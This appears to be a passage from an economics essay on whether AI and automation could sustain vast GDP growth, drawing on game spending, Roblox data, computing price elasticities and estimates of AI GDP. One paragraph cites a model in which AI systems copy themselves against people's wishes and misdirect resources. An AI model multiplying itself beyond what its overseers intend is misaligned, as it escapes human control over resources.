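The central bank may not always be able to do this. The interest rate that keeps everyone employed first rises above its starting level of 5.5 percent, then falls below it. In an economy where rates were already low, it could fall below zero, and central banks struggle to cut rates that far. Fornaro and Wolf suggest that governments could then subsidise employment. They predict only that policy could determine whether the economy slumps or booms.

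Automation could also cause the opposite problem, too little saving. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the young save from their wages and the old spend their savings. Automation lowers wages, so the young save less and the economy has fewer machines to go with its better software. In one simulation, income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. With a higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. On Empiricrafting's *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, Benzell pointed out that interest rates would be very high in such an economy, so a single patient group, such as a university endowment or the Catholic Church, could keep investing and eventually end the shortage.

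Redistribution would help more directly. If the island's workers could eat as much as the owners, demand would rise from 200 items a day to 2,200. The owners would lose almost nothing, since they want no more food and their machines are idle. The closer owners are to having enough, the less they lose by giving or by paying tax. Imas favours a public wealth fund that pays everyone a dividend from shares they cannot sell. Such a fund would matter a great deal because about a quarter of Americans have no wealth and 42 percent own no shares, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). But even 2,200 items is far below the 10,000 that the machines could make, so redistribution would not keep them all running unless people also found new things to want.

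Imas concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy. For that to happen, owners would have to reach a hard limit on what they wanted, their savings would have to stay out of investment, and governments and central banks would have to fail to respond. Trammell objected that these conditions were very implausible, and Imas replied that this was the point. Both expect owners to find new things to buy or build, and Patel finds it hard to imagine a world with human-level AI in which nobody wants to build more data centres. Imas still thinks weak demand could slow growth.

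Two other models reach pessimistic results for different reasons. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that lose customers when they lay off workers. In a market of ten equal firms, each firm keeps all the savings from its layoffs but suffers only a tenth of the lost sales. When there are many firms and AI costs 30 percent of a wage, the firms automate twice as much as would be best for their combined profits. A universal basic income would not change this incentive, but a tax on each automated task could. However, firms in the basic model always make and sell the same quantity, so the damage is to prices, profits and wages, not output. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) finds that output can fall, but in an economy where the only seller is also the only employer.

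### Growth through investment alone

Because GDP counts investment as well as consumption, it can keep growing as long as each year's robots build more robots the next year.

In the model of an automated economy described earlier, growth is faster if households stop wanting to consume more, provided that owners keep investing. The economy starts with $100 trillion of capital, which produces $60 trillion a year and wears out at 6 percent a year. Suppose households consume $24 trillion a year and never want more, and owners invest everything else. Investment rises from $36 trillion in the first year to $54 trillion in the second. Output reaches 1,000 times its starting level in a little over 17 years, when households consume 0.04 percent of it. If consumption had grown in step with output, this would have taken 26 years.

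The idea that growth might not need consumers is more than a century old. In *The Accumulation of Capital*, Luxemburg discusses the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, who argued in the 1890s that capital could keep accumulating regardless of consumption. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, describes people and machines in the same terms. People absorb consumption spending and supply labour, while machines absorb investment spending and supply capital services. Korinek argues that an economy made up only of machines is feasible, though that does not show anyone would choose to create one.

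People usually invest so that they or their heirs can consume more later. By that standard, 17 years of building machines would be worthwhile if households eventually wanted what the machines could make, but of little use if they were content with $24 trillion a year for ever.

The machines might also multiply against people's wishes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. If some machines copy themselves faster than they should and buyers cannot tell which ones, market prices no longer direct resources where people want them. Measured investment could then be high without serving any human purpose.

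### Buyers who never have enough

Some people seem to want wealth without limit. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who could take large dividends from Meta and spend them, but leaves most of the money in the company to build data centres. Only a few such people would be needed to keep the economy growing. Suppose 1 percent of all capital in the automated economy belongs to people who reinvest 60 percent of their income, and everyone else reinvests 30 percent. If the first group's capital grows by 30 percent a year and everyone else's by 12 percent, the first group would own half of all capital after 31 years.

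Trammell and Patel argue that something like this would follow full automation. In the past, when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Once machines could run without workers, that limit would disappear, and the most determined savers would eventually own nearly everything. Their main remedy is a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital.

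Large fortunes have not taken over the economy so far. Trammell thinks this is partly because heirs squander them and foundations spend them, though longer lives or better-designed trusts could prevent both. Imas doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. The rich have usually wanted admiration as well, and have bought things or built libraries to get it.

Owners can also want wealth without wanting machines. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the owners' love of wealth helps cause the slump, because they try to save money they could have spent. This desire supports growth only if interest rates lead them to put their savings into new capital. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* describes a more favourable case, in which owners save a larger share as they get richer and so keep the economy at a permanently high level of capital. But the economy may need a period of excessive optimism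 about AI to reach that level.

States could be another source of demand. Governments want more weapons when their rivals have more, so no fixed number is enough. Government purchases count toward GDP, so an arms race supplied by automated factories could raise it enormously without making either side safer. Ege Erdil told Patel that national security gives countries a strong reason to adopt AI, but also that the world has been surprisingly able to agree not to pursue some technologies.

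Some projects have no obvious end. On Empiricrafting, Andrey Fradkin suggests that a very rich society might explore space or build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy. Trammell adds that some utilitarians would use that energy to run simulations of happy beings, and would always see value in creating more. Patel imagines probes that travel to other stars and build copies of themselves. Another solar system is always useful to these probes because it provides material for more of them.

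AI systems might become buyers themselves. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which the number of intelligent machines grows so fast that consumption per mind falls as quickly as computer prices, while total growth speeds up. Total demand could therefore keep rising with the number of minds, even if each one bought little.

Whether an AI system's purchases counted as consumption would depend on its legal status. Suppose a system uses $40 of electricity to provide $100 of services to households. If a company owns the system, the electricity is an intermediate input, and only the $100 of services counts toward GDP. If the law treated the system as a person that owned itself, the electricity could count as its own consumption, as a worker's food does. The total would then be $140, even though the same electricity and services were produced.

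### What human wants limit

People's tastes and waking hours limit how much they can consume of any fixed list of goods, but not how many machines an economy can build, as long as someone who controls enough resources wants more of them. But real GDP weights each good by what buyers spend on it, so extra machines add much to real GDP only if buyers keep valuing them.

The 17-year example avoids this problem by treating machines and consumer goods as a single product that always sells at one price. Trammell calls such a product a "chimera". If one robot could build 100 more within a year while the number of ballerinas stayed the same, robots would become much cheaper compared with ballet. Suppose an economy initially spends half its money on new machines and half on consumption that no longer grows. Suppose also that the number of machines it makes rises by 30 percent a year, while their price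 relative to consumer goods falls by 35 percent a year. Real GDP then grows by about 15 percent in the first year, 5 percent after ten years and 1 percent after twenty. It never rises above about three times its starting level, even though machine output keeps growing.

Trammell agreed with Patel that a single titan of industry who kept wanting more robots could prevent this by holding up their value. Real GDP could then rise a thousandfold while most people consumed no more than before. Whether that growth was worth having would depend on what the titan did with the robots.

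## What game purchases show about demand for digital goods

People could keep buying more without filling their homes if they bought digital goods. Video game players already spend real money on swords, costumes and dance moves that exist only as data, and that the publisher could give to everyone at almost no cost.

### The size of the market

Players worldwide spent $195.6 billion on game content in 2025, or about $24 for each person alive. That was about 0.17 percent of world output, which was about $117 trillion. The spending figure comes from *The State of Video Gaming in 2026* (Ball, 2026), an annual survey by the industry analyst Matthew Ball, as cited in GamesBeat's *Can gaming win the battle for attention with other entertainment?*

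Spending on games has risen by 40 percent since 2019, according to an interview with Ball in GamesBeat's *Are we hiding from the truth of gaming’s attention war?* American consumer prices rose by about 26 percent over the same period, so spending adjusted for inflation grew by about 11 percent in six years, or 1.8 percent a year, which is slower than the world economy. This adjustment measures spending by what else the money could have bought, so it understates the growth in games themselves if a dollar now buys a better game than it did in 2019.

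Most spending on games now goes on purchases inside them. Electronic Arts, which publishes football and shooting games, gets nearly three-quarters of its revenue from what it calls live services, mainly extra content and subscriptions for games people already play. Roblox is a platform where users build games that others can play for free. In its shareholder letter for the second quarter of 2026, Roblox (2026) reported that nearly all its sales are of a virtual currency, which players exchange for items.

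Companies rarely publish a separate figure for cosmetic items, which change only how a character looks. Fortnite's revenue gives some idea of how much people will pay for them. The game is free, and its main mode sells nothing that helps a player win. Financial records that emerged in a lawsuit between Apple and Fortnite's maker, Epic Games, show that Fortnite earned more than $9 billion in 2018 and 2019 together, mostly from costumes. That was about 3 percent of what the world spent on games.

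The demand for digital goods in games is real, but the games market is small compared with the world economy. If the output of games doubled in a year and games kept their share of spending, world growth would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. For games alone to make the world economy a thousand times larger, people would have to buy about 600,000 times as much game content at today's prices.

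### Why people pay

Vili Lehdonvirta's *Virtual Item Sales as a Revenue Model* (2009) divides the qualities that make players buy an item into functional, hedonic and social ones. A sword that hits harder has functional appeal. A costume may have hedonic appeal because it looks good or suits the player's character, and social appeal because it shows other players that its owner is rich, is skilful or joined early.

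These motives differ in how far they could support growth. A costume that a player simply likes is just as good when a million others have it, so the publisher can sell more copies without making anyone's worse. But if players fight each other, a stronger sword stops being an advantage once their opponents have bought one too, and everyone has paid without getting ahead.

Publishers can also create the problem that an item solves. A game may make players wait eight hours for a building to finish, then offer to finish it at once for a dollar. That dollar counts as consumer spending like any other. But if the publisher had left out the wait, players would have been at least as well off without paying, unless they enjoy waiting.

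Status is the hardest motive to satisfy by making more goods. In experiments by Imas and Madarasz, people would pay about twice as much for a product once others could not have it, which suggests that exclusivity can be worth as much as the product itself. Physical goods get some of their exclusivity from the cost of making them, but a digital item is exclusive only through artificial scarcity, meaning that the seller refuses to make more copies.

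### What happens when a rare item becomes common

Suppose a publisher sells 1,000 copies of a hat for $200 each. Buyers think the design is worth $2 and pay the other $198 because hardly anyone else will have it. If the publisher then lets everyone buy the hat, nobody will pay more than about $2. The first buyers still have the same hat, but they have lost the exclusivity that accounted for $198 of the price.

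Something close to this experiment has happened in the shooting game Counter-Strike. Players can decorate their weapons, and the most valuable decorations are rare knives and gloves, which don't help a player win. For years the main way to get a new one was to open loot boxes, sealed virtual cases with random contents. Valve, the game's publisher, sells the keys that open them for about $2.50 each, and roughly one case in 400 contains a knife or gloves. A player would therefore spend about $1,000 on keys, on average, to find one.

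In October 2025 Valve added another way to get a knife or a pair of gloves, by letting players exchange five items from the grade just below. The prices of many knives quickly fell by around half, while the prices of the items players could exchange for them rose sharply. Price-tracking sites had valued all the items in the game at nearly $6 billion, and within about two days that total dropped by more than a quarter.

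The knives looked the same after the change, so their appearance cannot explain the fall in price. Many buyers had been paying for rarity, or hoping to resell to someone who would. The episode is an imperfect test because some owners were speculators who may have panicked, and because Valve only loosened the limit on supply rather than giving a knife to everyone who asked, which would have reduced the price to zero.

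Publishers know this, so they usually leave the old rare items alone and release new ones. This gives the market for status some room to grow, because a publisher can keep inventing designs and selling each in small numbers. But a rare item only impresses people who recognise it, and if a game had ten thousand different rare hats, most players would recognise few of them.

### What counts as output

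When a publisher sells a player a costume, the sale counts towards GDP as consumer spending. A resale between players mostly doesn't count because, as with the sale of a used car, nobody has produced anything new. If one player sells another an in-game knife for $100 on Valve's marketplace, Valve adds a commission of about 15 percent, and only the commission counts, because it pays for a service.

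The value of items that players already own is not output either. When Counter-Strike's items lost more than a quarter of their value, their owners were poorer on paper, but the loss did not reduce GDP, just as earlier price rises had not increased it. Even when the publisher is the seller, doubling the price of the same costume is only inflation.

Rare items can also lead statisticians to overstate growth in output. If the publisher in the hat example sold 100,000 hats at $2 instead of 1,000 at $200, it would earn the same $200,000. Statisticians who treated every hat as the same good would record a hundredfold rise in hat output, even though the people who cared most about hats had lost the rarity they wanted. To avoid this, they would have to count rare and common hats as different products, which no statistics office could do for every item in every game.

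In *Virtual Worlds* (2001), the economist Edward Castronova studied EverQuest, an online fantasy game whose players were selling its currency and characters to each other for dollars on auction sites. He used those prices to value everything that players earned in the game, and estimated its yearly output at $2,266 per person, between the figures for Russia and Bulgaria.

The study showed that people would pay and work for virtual things, which surprised many economists at the time. But the figure is far too high as a measure of GDP. Most players never sold anything, and the price would have collapsed if they had all tried to. They actually paid the publisher a subscription of about $10 a month, or $120 a year.

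### Five cents an hour

Roblox publishes both its revenue and the hours people spend on its platform, so readers can calculate what this kind of entertainment earns per hour. In the second quarter of 2026, people spent 29 billion hours on the platform and the company reported revenue of $1,469 million, or 5.1 cents an hour.

Roblox's revenue lags behind what players spend because the company spreads most sales over 27 months, the average time a paying user stays. In the third quarter, for example, revenue rose 16 percent from a year earlier (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls*), while players were spending less. Bookings, the value of sales made in the period, are a better guide to spending. The table adds figures for 2023 from TipRanks, for the summer of 2025 from Roblox's *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and for the following quarter from GamesBeat's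 *Roblox stock rises 20% after earnings*.

| Quarter | Hours played (billions) | Bookings (millions) | Bookings per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2023 | 16 | $840 | 5.2 cents |
| July–September 2025 | 39.6 | $1,922 | 4.9 cents |
| October–December 2025 | 35 | $2,200 | 6.3 cents |
| April–June 2026 | 29 | $1,557 | 5.4 cents |

The number of hours people spent on Roblox more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but spending per hour hardly changed, apart from a rise in the quarter that includes Christmas. After inflation, it fell slightly. Roblox grew by attracting more people for more time.

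Time limits how much this kind of spending can grow. The average person who opens Roblox on a given day already spends about 2.6 hours there. If everyone on Earth played for all 16 of their waking hours every day, at the 5.4 cents an hour Roblox earns, they would spend about $2.6 trillion a year, or roughly 2 percent of today's world output. In an economy a thousand times larger, each person would have to find a use for about $2,400 of output per waking hour, about 45,000 times what Roblox earns per hour of play.

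The figure is so low partly because most of the players are children. Of the users whose age Roblox has checked, 35 percent are under 13 and another 38 percent are under 18. But American adults on the platform spend only a little over 50 percent more than American children do, so an older audience would not raise the figure much. Netflix, which most adults can afford, earns more per hour, but not vastly more. TSOH Investment Research (2026), in *Roblox*, puts viewing on Netflix at about 195 billion hours in a year. Netflix took in about $45 billion in 2025, or about 23 cents an hour.

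Digital entertainment also costs money to provide. In the second quarter, Roblox paid $363 million to the people who make its games and about the same amount for infrastructure and safety, or about 1.3 cents per hour of play for each. Its total costs, including staff and payment fees, were 5.9 cents an hour, and it lost money.

### More games and the same number of hours

Ball's chapter "Video Games Are Losing the Attention War", in the 2026 survey, covers eight rich countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany. According to Kotaku, Ball blames other things people do on screens in their free time, including short videos, sports betting, online casinos and pornography. Verdict reports that the typical TikTok user spends 97 minutes a day on its Android app, while people who play casual games spend about 30 minutes a day on them. The gap is wide, though the figures come from different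 firms and may not be strictly comparable.

If attention is the limit, one successful game should mostly take players from others. What happened in 2025 fits this fairly well. Two new games on Roblox drew huge audiences, and one of them had 25 million people playing at once. Time on the platform rose by 91 percent in a year and bookings by 70 percent. Yet worldwide spending on games rose by only 5.3 percent in 2025, or less than 3 percent after inflation. Roblox has less than 4 percent of the market, but its extra sales that year were equal to about a quarter of the industry's growth.

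The fashion then passed, and hours on Roblox fell for three quarters in a row, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox revenue rises 36% Y/Y* (2026). They were still 5 percent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

AI has made games much cheaper to produce. According to Roblox's third-quarter results, described in Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026), creators made two hit games almost entirely with AI. After a trial launch in four countries, a tool that turns a written request into a playable game had attracted 500,000 users, who had published more than 70,000 games. Daily uploads of new items had tripled in a month. In the same quarter, bookings fell 12 percent from a year earlier and daily users fell 9 percent.

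The quarter shows that a large increase in new digital goods can happen without any rise in spending. It does not show that AI games put people off, because it is being compared with Roblox's best quarter ever for player numbers, new safety checks had driven some users away, and Roblox had begun recommending games that keep people for longer over games that earn more per hour. David Baszucki, the head of Roblox, draws a similar lesson in the company's statement, which Takahashi quotes: "When anyone can create a game, what matters most is scaled distribution". He ranks helping players find something they like next.

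Publishers' operating margins are lower than in 2019 despite the 40 percent rise in spending, and the industry has cut 44,000 jobs in four years, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Making a game that people will choose over thousands of others has become expensive, even though copying one costs almost nothing.

### Who spends the money

Spending averages five cents an hour, but most players pay nothing. Roblox has 27 million paying users in a typical month and 123 million users on a typical day. Since more people use it in a month than in a day, fewer than 22 percent of its monthly users pay. Those who pay spend about $19 a month.

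In *Secondary analysis of loot box data* (2021), James Close and colleagues combined surveys of 7,767 loot box buyers. The top 5 percent, who spent more than $100 a month, provided half the revenue.

Close and colleagues found no clear link between what people earned and what they spent on loot boxes, but spending did rise with buyers' scores on a test for problem gambling. Loot boxes resemble gambling more than other game purchases do, so these findings may not hold for costumes. Where they do hold, making everyone richer would not by itself raise spending much, and some of the existing spending is a poor guide to what people want.

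Comparing countries is more encouraging. PocketGamer.biz reports that the United States and Canada accounted for $846 million of Roblox's revenue in the second quarter, from 22 million daily users, or about $38 a user, compared with about $6 in the rest of the world. North Americans are also several times richer than the average person elsewhere, so spending on games may rise roughly in line with income across countries. Part of the gap, though, is due to Roblox charging lower prices in poorer places. Even if spending did keep pace with income as the economy grew, games would remain about a sixth of 1 percent of the economy and would not drive its growth.

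### Whether cheaper items would mean more spending

In *A Test of the Law of Demand in a Virtual World*, Castronova and colleagues (2008) measured how strongly players respond to the price of a virtual item. They randomly assigned players to one of two copies of a fantasy game called Arden, which were identical except that a health potion cost twice as much in the second. Over a month, players in the second copy bought 43 percent fewer potions.

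People in a fantasy world respond to prices in much the way that shoppers do. Players in the world where potions cost twice as much bought 57 percent as many, so they spent 14 percent more on potions in total. Halving the price therefore lowered spending. The result corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.8, so potions would lose weight in real GDP as they got cheaper. The experiment had only 43 players, who bought one kind of potion with the game's own money, so it cannot settle whether digital goods in general are like this. A larger test with a range of real prices would help this debate a great deal.

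### How much people value the time

The time people spend on games is also evidence of demand. Since 2000, young American men have cut their working hours more than older men have, and over part of that period they spent much more time on games. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2017), Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils and colleagues asked whether better games were part of the reason young men worked less.

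"Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men" first estimates how people divide up extra free time. For men aged 21 to 30, it finds that gaming and other recreational computing is a "leisure luxury", meaning that its share of their leisure rises when they have more leisure. The paper then calculates how much more time young men spent on recreational computing than this alone would predict, and treats the excess as a sign that the technology had improved. It estimates that the improvements since 2004 explain about half the increase in young men's leisure and cut their working hours by 1.5 to 3 percent.

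The method can't observe the quality of games directly, so it would count anything else that made computers more attractive to young men, such as having more friends online, as better technology. But if the estimate is roughly right, it is the best evidence that people strongly want digital goods. A man who plays games when he could be earning $20 an hour gives up nearly 400 times what Roblox makes from an hour of play.

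The same estimate suggests that games are unlikely to raise GDP. When that man works an hour less to play games, the economy loses about $20 of output and gains a few cents of spending on entertainment. Better games may therefore have made young men happier while slightly shrinking the measured economy. Full automation would remove the loss, since machines would do the work anyway, but the gain would still be small. Someone who spent a 40-hour work week on Roblox instead would add about $2 to the company's bookings.

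### How far games can stand for other digital goods

People want digital entertainment enough to give it a large part of their lives, but they seem to spend little money on it per hour, probably because of competition. There is so much of it, and so much is free, that no seller can charge a lot for an hour. Sellers do better when they can restrict supply, as with rare in-game knives, but then they can't expand output without destroying the value. Neither case looks like an industry whose real GDP could grow a thousandfold.

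A much better product might escape this. People will pay $20 an hour for a seat at a play, and more for a holiday. If someone built a virtual world as good as a holiday and nobody else could match it, billions of people could pay a high price for it at once, and the sales would count in full. Copyright might prevent exact copies, but it would not stop rivals from using AI to build worlds just as good. Once there were many such worlds, the price would fall towards the cost of running the computers.

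Games also demand more of the customer's time than most digital goods, and an hour spent on one game can't be spent on another. Software that does someone's accounts takes up none of their evening and may save them time. A new medicine, whose design is also digital, takes hardly any of a patient's time. The limits on attention that hold back Roblox are therefore weak evidence of how much people would pay for goods like these.

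## What cheap computing and AI show about demand

Unlike games, computing takes up little of anyone's attention, since a phone does billions of calculations that its owner never notices. Computing also has the longest record of any digital good.

### Seven trillion times cheaper

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared the speed and cost of 253 devices with those of pencil and paper. Arithmetic that took a clerk 278 hours by hand cost about $460 in 2006 money. A typical 1960s computer did the same work for 3 cents, and one from the early 2000s did it for about a seventy-millionth of a cent. Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

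Nearly all of that fall came after the Second World War. Before the war, computing improved by about 3 percent a year, roughly as fast as the rest of the economy. After 1980 the price fell by almost half every year. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the price has kept falling, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

Computers' share of the economy has hardly moved by comparison. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Charles Jones said that the share of American GDP paid to computers rose from 2.5 to 3.1 percent in the 1990s, then fell to 2 percent over the next 25 years. In a 2026 talk, he showed that the share for information technology as a whole peaked at just under 4.5 percent in 2000 and is now about 3 percent, according to survival8's write-up, *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026). Both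 shares have fallen by about a third since 2000.

Because computing makes up such a small share of GDP, a thousandfold increase in it would raise real GDP by only about 19 percent, assuming the share stays at 2.5 percent.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that software and software research provided half of the 2 percent annual growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. That contribution of one percentage point a year is large by ordinary standards, but an economy growing at that rate would take almost 700 years to become a thousand times larger.

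### What one more transistor is worth

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years. It describes the behavior of buyers as well as the progress of engineers. A firm keeps buying computing until one more unit is worth only what it costs. If the price halves and firms buy more, the last unit they buy must be worth half as much to them as the last unit they bought at the old price.

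Trammell gave Patel a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which "every 18 months, the value of computation halves". The military used some of the first electronic computers to calculate the paths of shells, and manufacturers now put chips in toothbrushes. The early uses are still valuable, but they no longer set the price of computation.

Whether total spending rises or falls as a good gets cheaper depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. For large changes it is

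elasticity = ln(rise in quantity) / ln(fall in price)

with both changes written as multiples. Suppose people buy 100 units of computing at $10 each. The price then falls tenfold, to $1, and they buy eight times as much. They used to spend $1,000 and now spend $800. The elasticity is ln(8)/ln(10), or 0.90. If they had bought twelve times as much, they would have spent $1,200, and the elasticity would have been 1.08. Spending rises when the elasticity is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. For a good that takes a small part of people's budgets, this number is almost the same as the elasticity of substitution between that good and everything else.

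In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain was burning more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. An engine that needs half as much coal makes its work cheaper, and if people then want more than twice as much work, they burn more coal in total. This is Jevons's paradox, and it requires an elasticity of demand above 1.

People who sell AI often cite Jevons' paradox. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, quote Satya Nadella of Microsoft saying that it "strikes again", and Sam Altman of OpenAI writing that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that lower prices lead to "much more use". But if use rose only eightfold while prices fell tenfold, there would be much more use and sellers' revenue would still fall by a fifth.

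Since 2000, the price elasticity of demand for computing has been close to the dividing line of 1. If computing's price fell a thousandfold relative to other goods over 25 years, or about 24 percent a year, and its share of GDP went from 3 to 2 percent, the elasticity was about 0.94. Official statistics show a much smaller fall in price. Conversable Economist notes that the consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. At that rate, the price would have fallen about 14-fold in 25 years, and the elasticity would be 0.85.

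Both figures are far above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the elasticity between tasks. By their formula, if a task's output grew a thousandfold relative to total output, its share of income would shrink by a factor of ten million. Computers lost only a third of their share, probably because people kept finding new uses for them. So 0.94 seems to be an average of old uses, which people soon had enough of, and a steady supply of new ones. It would be a poor guide to the future if new uses stopped coming or came faster.

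### An industry that grew 744-fold in two years

The record for AI is shorter and more extreme. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) use the electricity consumption of American data centres and the types of chips inside them to work out how many hours the chips ran. They multiply those hours by the rental price of each type of chip, which puts spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023 and $219 billion in 2025. They assume that half of the computing trained new models and half ran existing ones for users, because companies don't publish the split.

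Korinek and McKelvey then treat the AI industry as a separate economy that trades with the rest. It sells AI services, invests in new models, and imports electricity and labour. Its output minus its imports is its "AI GDP", which came to about $250 billion in 2025. That is about 0.8 percent of American GDP, or roughly the revenue of the country's passenger airlines. The figure includes $164 billion of sales that they did not observe but estimated by assuming that AI services sell for one and a half times the cost of the computing.

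To calculate real growth, Korinek and McKelvey need to know how fast AI has become cheaper. AI companies charge by the token, which is a fragment of a word. For each level of performance, they track the cheapest model available and find that the price per token fell 35-fold a year. Models also came to use about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, so the price of an answer fell 16-fold a year. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by two-thirds a year. On these figures, real AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in 2024 and again in 2025, a 744-fold rise over the two years.

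By this measure, an American industry came close to thousandfold growth while the country's GDP kept growing 2 to 3 percent a year. Much of AI's output is an intermediate input to other products, and statisticians do not adjust for quality nearly this fast. A 20 to 30 percent yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices already counts as extreme. The industry is also still small, because prices have fallen almost as fast as quantities have risen.

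Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the improvement in AI had passed straight into final products, it would have added at most 2 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. That upper limit depends heavily on which year's prices one uses. AI's growth in 2025 would have raised GDP by about 9 percent at 2024 prices but by less than 1 percent at 2025 prices. The official method averages the two.

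A larger doubt is whether users got close to 27 times as much from AI each year. Conversable Economist objects that extra speed and power may be worth little once a tool is good enough for the job. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain.

### What AI prices and spending imply so far

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper vary widely. In work for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing a given task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

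Using 21,024 posted prices, Zhu (2026) finds in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price per token at a given capability fell much more slowly, by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. All of the decline came from new models that were better but cost about as much as the old ones, and there was no decline in the first seven months of 2026. Unlike Emberson and Roodman, who follow the cheapest way to get a result, Zhu averages over everything on sale, including models that few careful buyers would choose.

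Spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold a year in Korinek and McKelvey's data. The table shows the quantity and elasticity this growth would imply under each price estimate, though Zhu's estimate covers a slightly later period.

| Price estimate | Fall in price per year | Growth in quantity per year | Apparent elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 4-fold | 2.7 |
| Emberson and Roodman | 13-fold | 31-fold | 1.3 |
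| Korinek and McKelvey | 16-fold | 39-fold | 1.3 |

All three are above 1, as Jevons's paradox requires, but none is a true price elasticity. Models gained new abilities over this period and millions of people tried them for the first time, so spending would have grown even at constant prices. The estimate based on the slowest fall in price is the highest because it attributes the most growth to each price cut.

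Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending is a bet on future customers, but current customers are also paying a great deal. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts yearly revenue at roughly $14 million per employee at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI.

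The best evidence against Trammell's pessimistic reading is Patel's point that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip released in 2022, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, although newer chips are much better and there are far more of them. Better models have made an hour on the same chip more valuable. The increase could reflect a temporary shortage that ends when chip factories catch up, but one would not expect it if buyers were running out of uses for computing.

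### The value of free services

Sales figures don't include the many people who use AI without paying. Economists call the gap between the most a buyer would pay and what they do pay consumer surplus. When the price of computing fell from $10 to $1 in the example, buyers spent $200 less but ended up about $2,060 better off, assuming that demand rose smoothly as the price fell. Real GDP would capture most of this gain, because statisticians would record eight times as much computing. They can't do the same for a service that has always been free, because they weight quantities by price and its price is zero.

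Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed a measure called GDP-B, which adds to GDP an estimate of the value it misses. To make the estimate, researchers offer people varying amounts of money to give up a service for a while and find the amount that half of them accept. In some versions, researchers pay a few participants and check that those people stop using the service. In a 2017 survey, the median American wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year and about $320 to go without social media. Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis later estimated that American users would want an average of $98 to give up generative AI for a month. That implies a total value to those users of $97 billion in 2024, or about 0.3 percent of GDP.

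These surveys are good evidence that free services are worth more than their revenue, but the dollar amounts are much less reliable. People tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and few households could pay $17,500 a year for search engines. The answers can't be added up either, because someone who lost only search engines could ask a chatbot, while someone who lost both would be much worse off. A person might also want money to leave social media while their friends stay, yet prefer that nobody used it.

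Old goods have large surpluses too. Most people would have to be paid a fortune to give up tap water, so a measure that added the surplus from digital services alone would exaggerate how digital the economy had become. Korinek and McKelvey cite two earlier studies, by David Byrne and colleagues and by Chad Syverson, that looked for a large hidden contribution from the internet. Both concluded that measurement errors are real but too small to explain the slowdown in measured productivity growth.

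### When AI does whole jobs

If computing stayed at 2.5 percent of GDP, it would have to grow by a factor of 10^120 to make the economy a thousand times larger. That number far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80. If digital goods held half of all spending, a millionfold rise would be enough, and AI would achieve it in a little over four years at the rate Korinek and McKelvey estimate. A thousandfold rise in real GDP through digital goods therefore depends mostly on whether they can gain a large share of spending and keep it as they get cheaper.

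Better chips and free websites had a limited effect on the economy because they were useful only as far as people had the time and skill to use them. Korinek and McKelvey think AI might have a larger effect. AI that could replace a worker would compete for the money spent on wages, which make up more than half of all income. Its price might then fall more slowly, because buyers would compare it with the cost of a person rather than with last year's model.

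Narayanan and Pace reach a similar conclusion. In their model, as the price of AI falls, its share of revenue approaches 100 percent only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work is above 1. They assume that the elasticity rises as computing grows, and the rough values they suggest would take it from 0 to 1 in about 20 years. But they chose this relationship for its simplicity and did not measure it.

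Replacing workers would not be enough by itself to make the economy a thousand times larger. If AI could do everything a bookkeeper does, firms would switch to it for a small saving, and AI would soon have the whole market. But if competition among AI companies then cut the price of bookkeeping a hundredfold, firms would have to buy a hundred times as much to keep spending the same amount, and hardly any firm would want that much. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can fully replace people within a task, but the tasks themselves remain complements.

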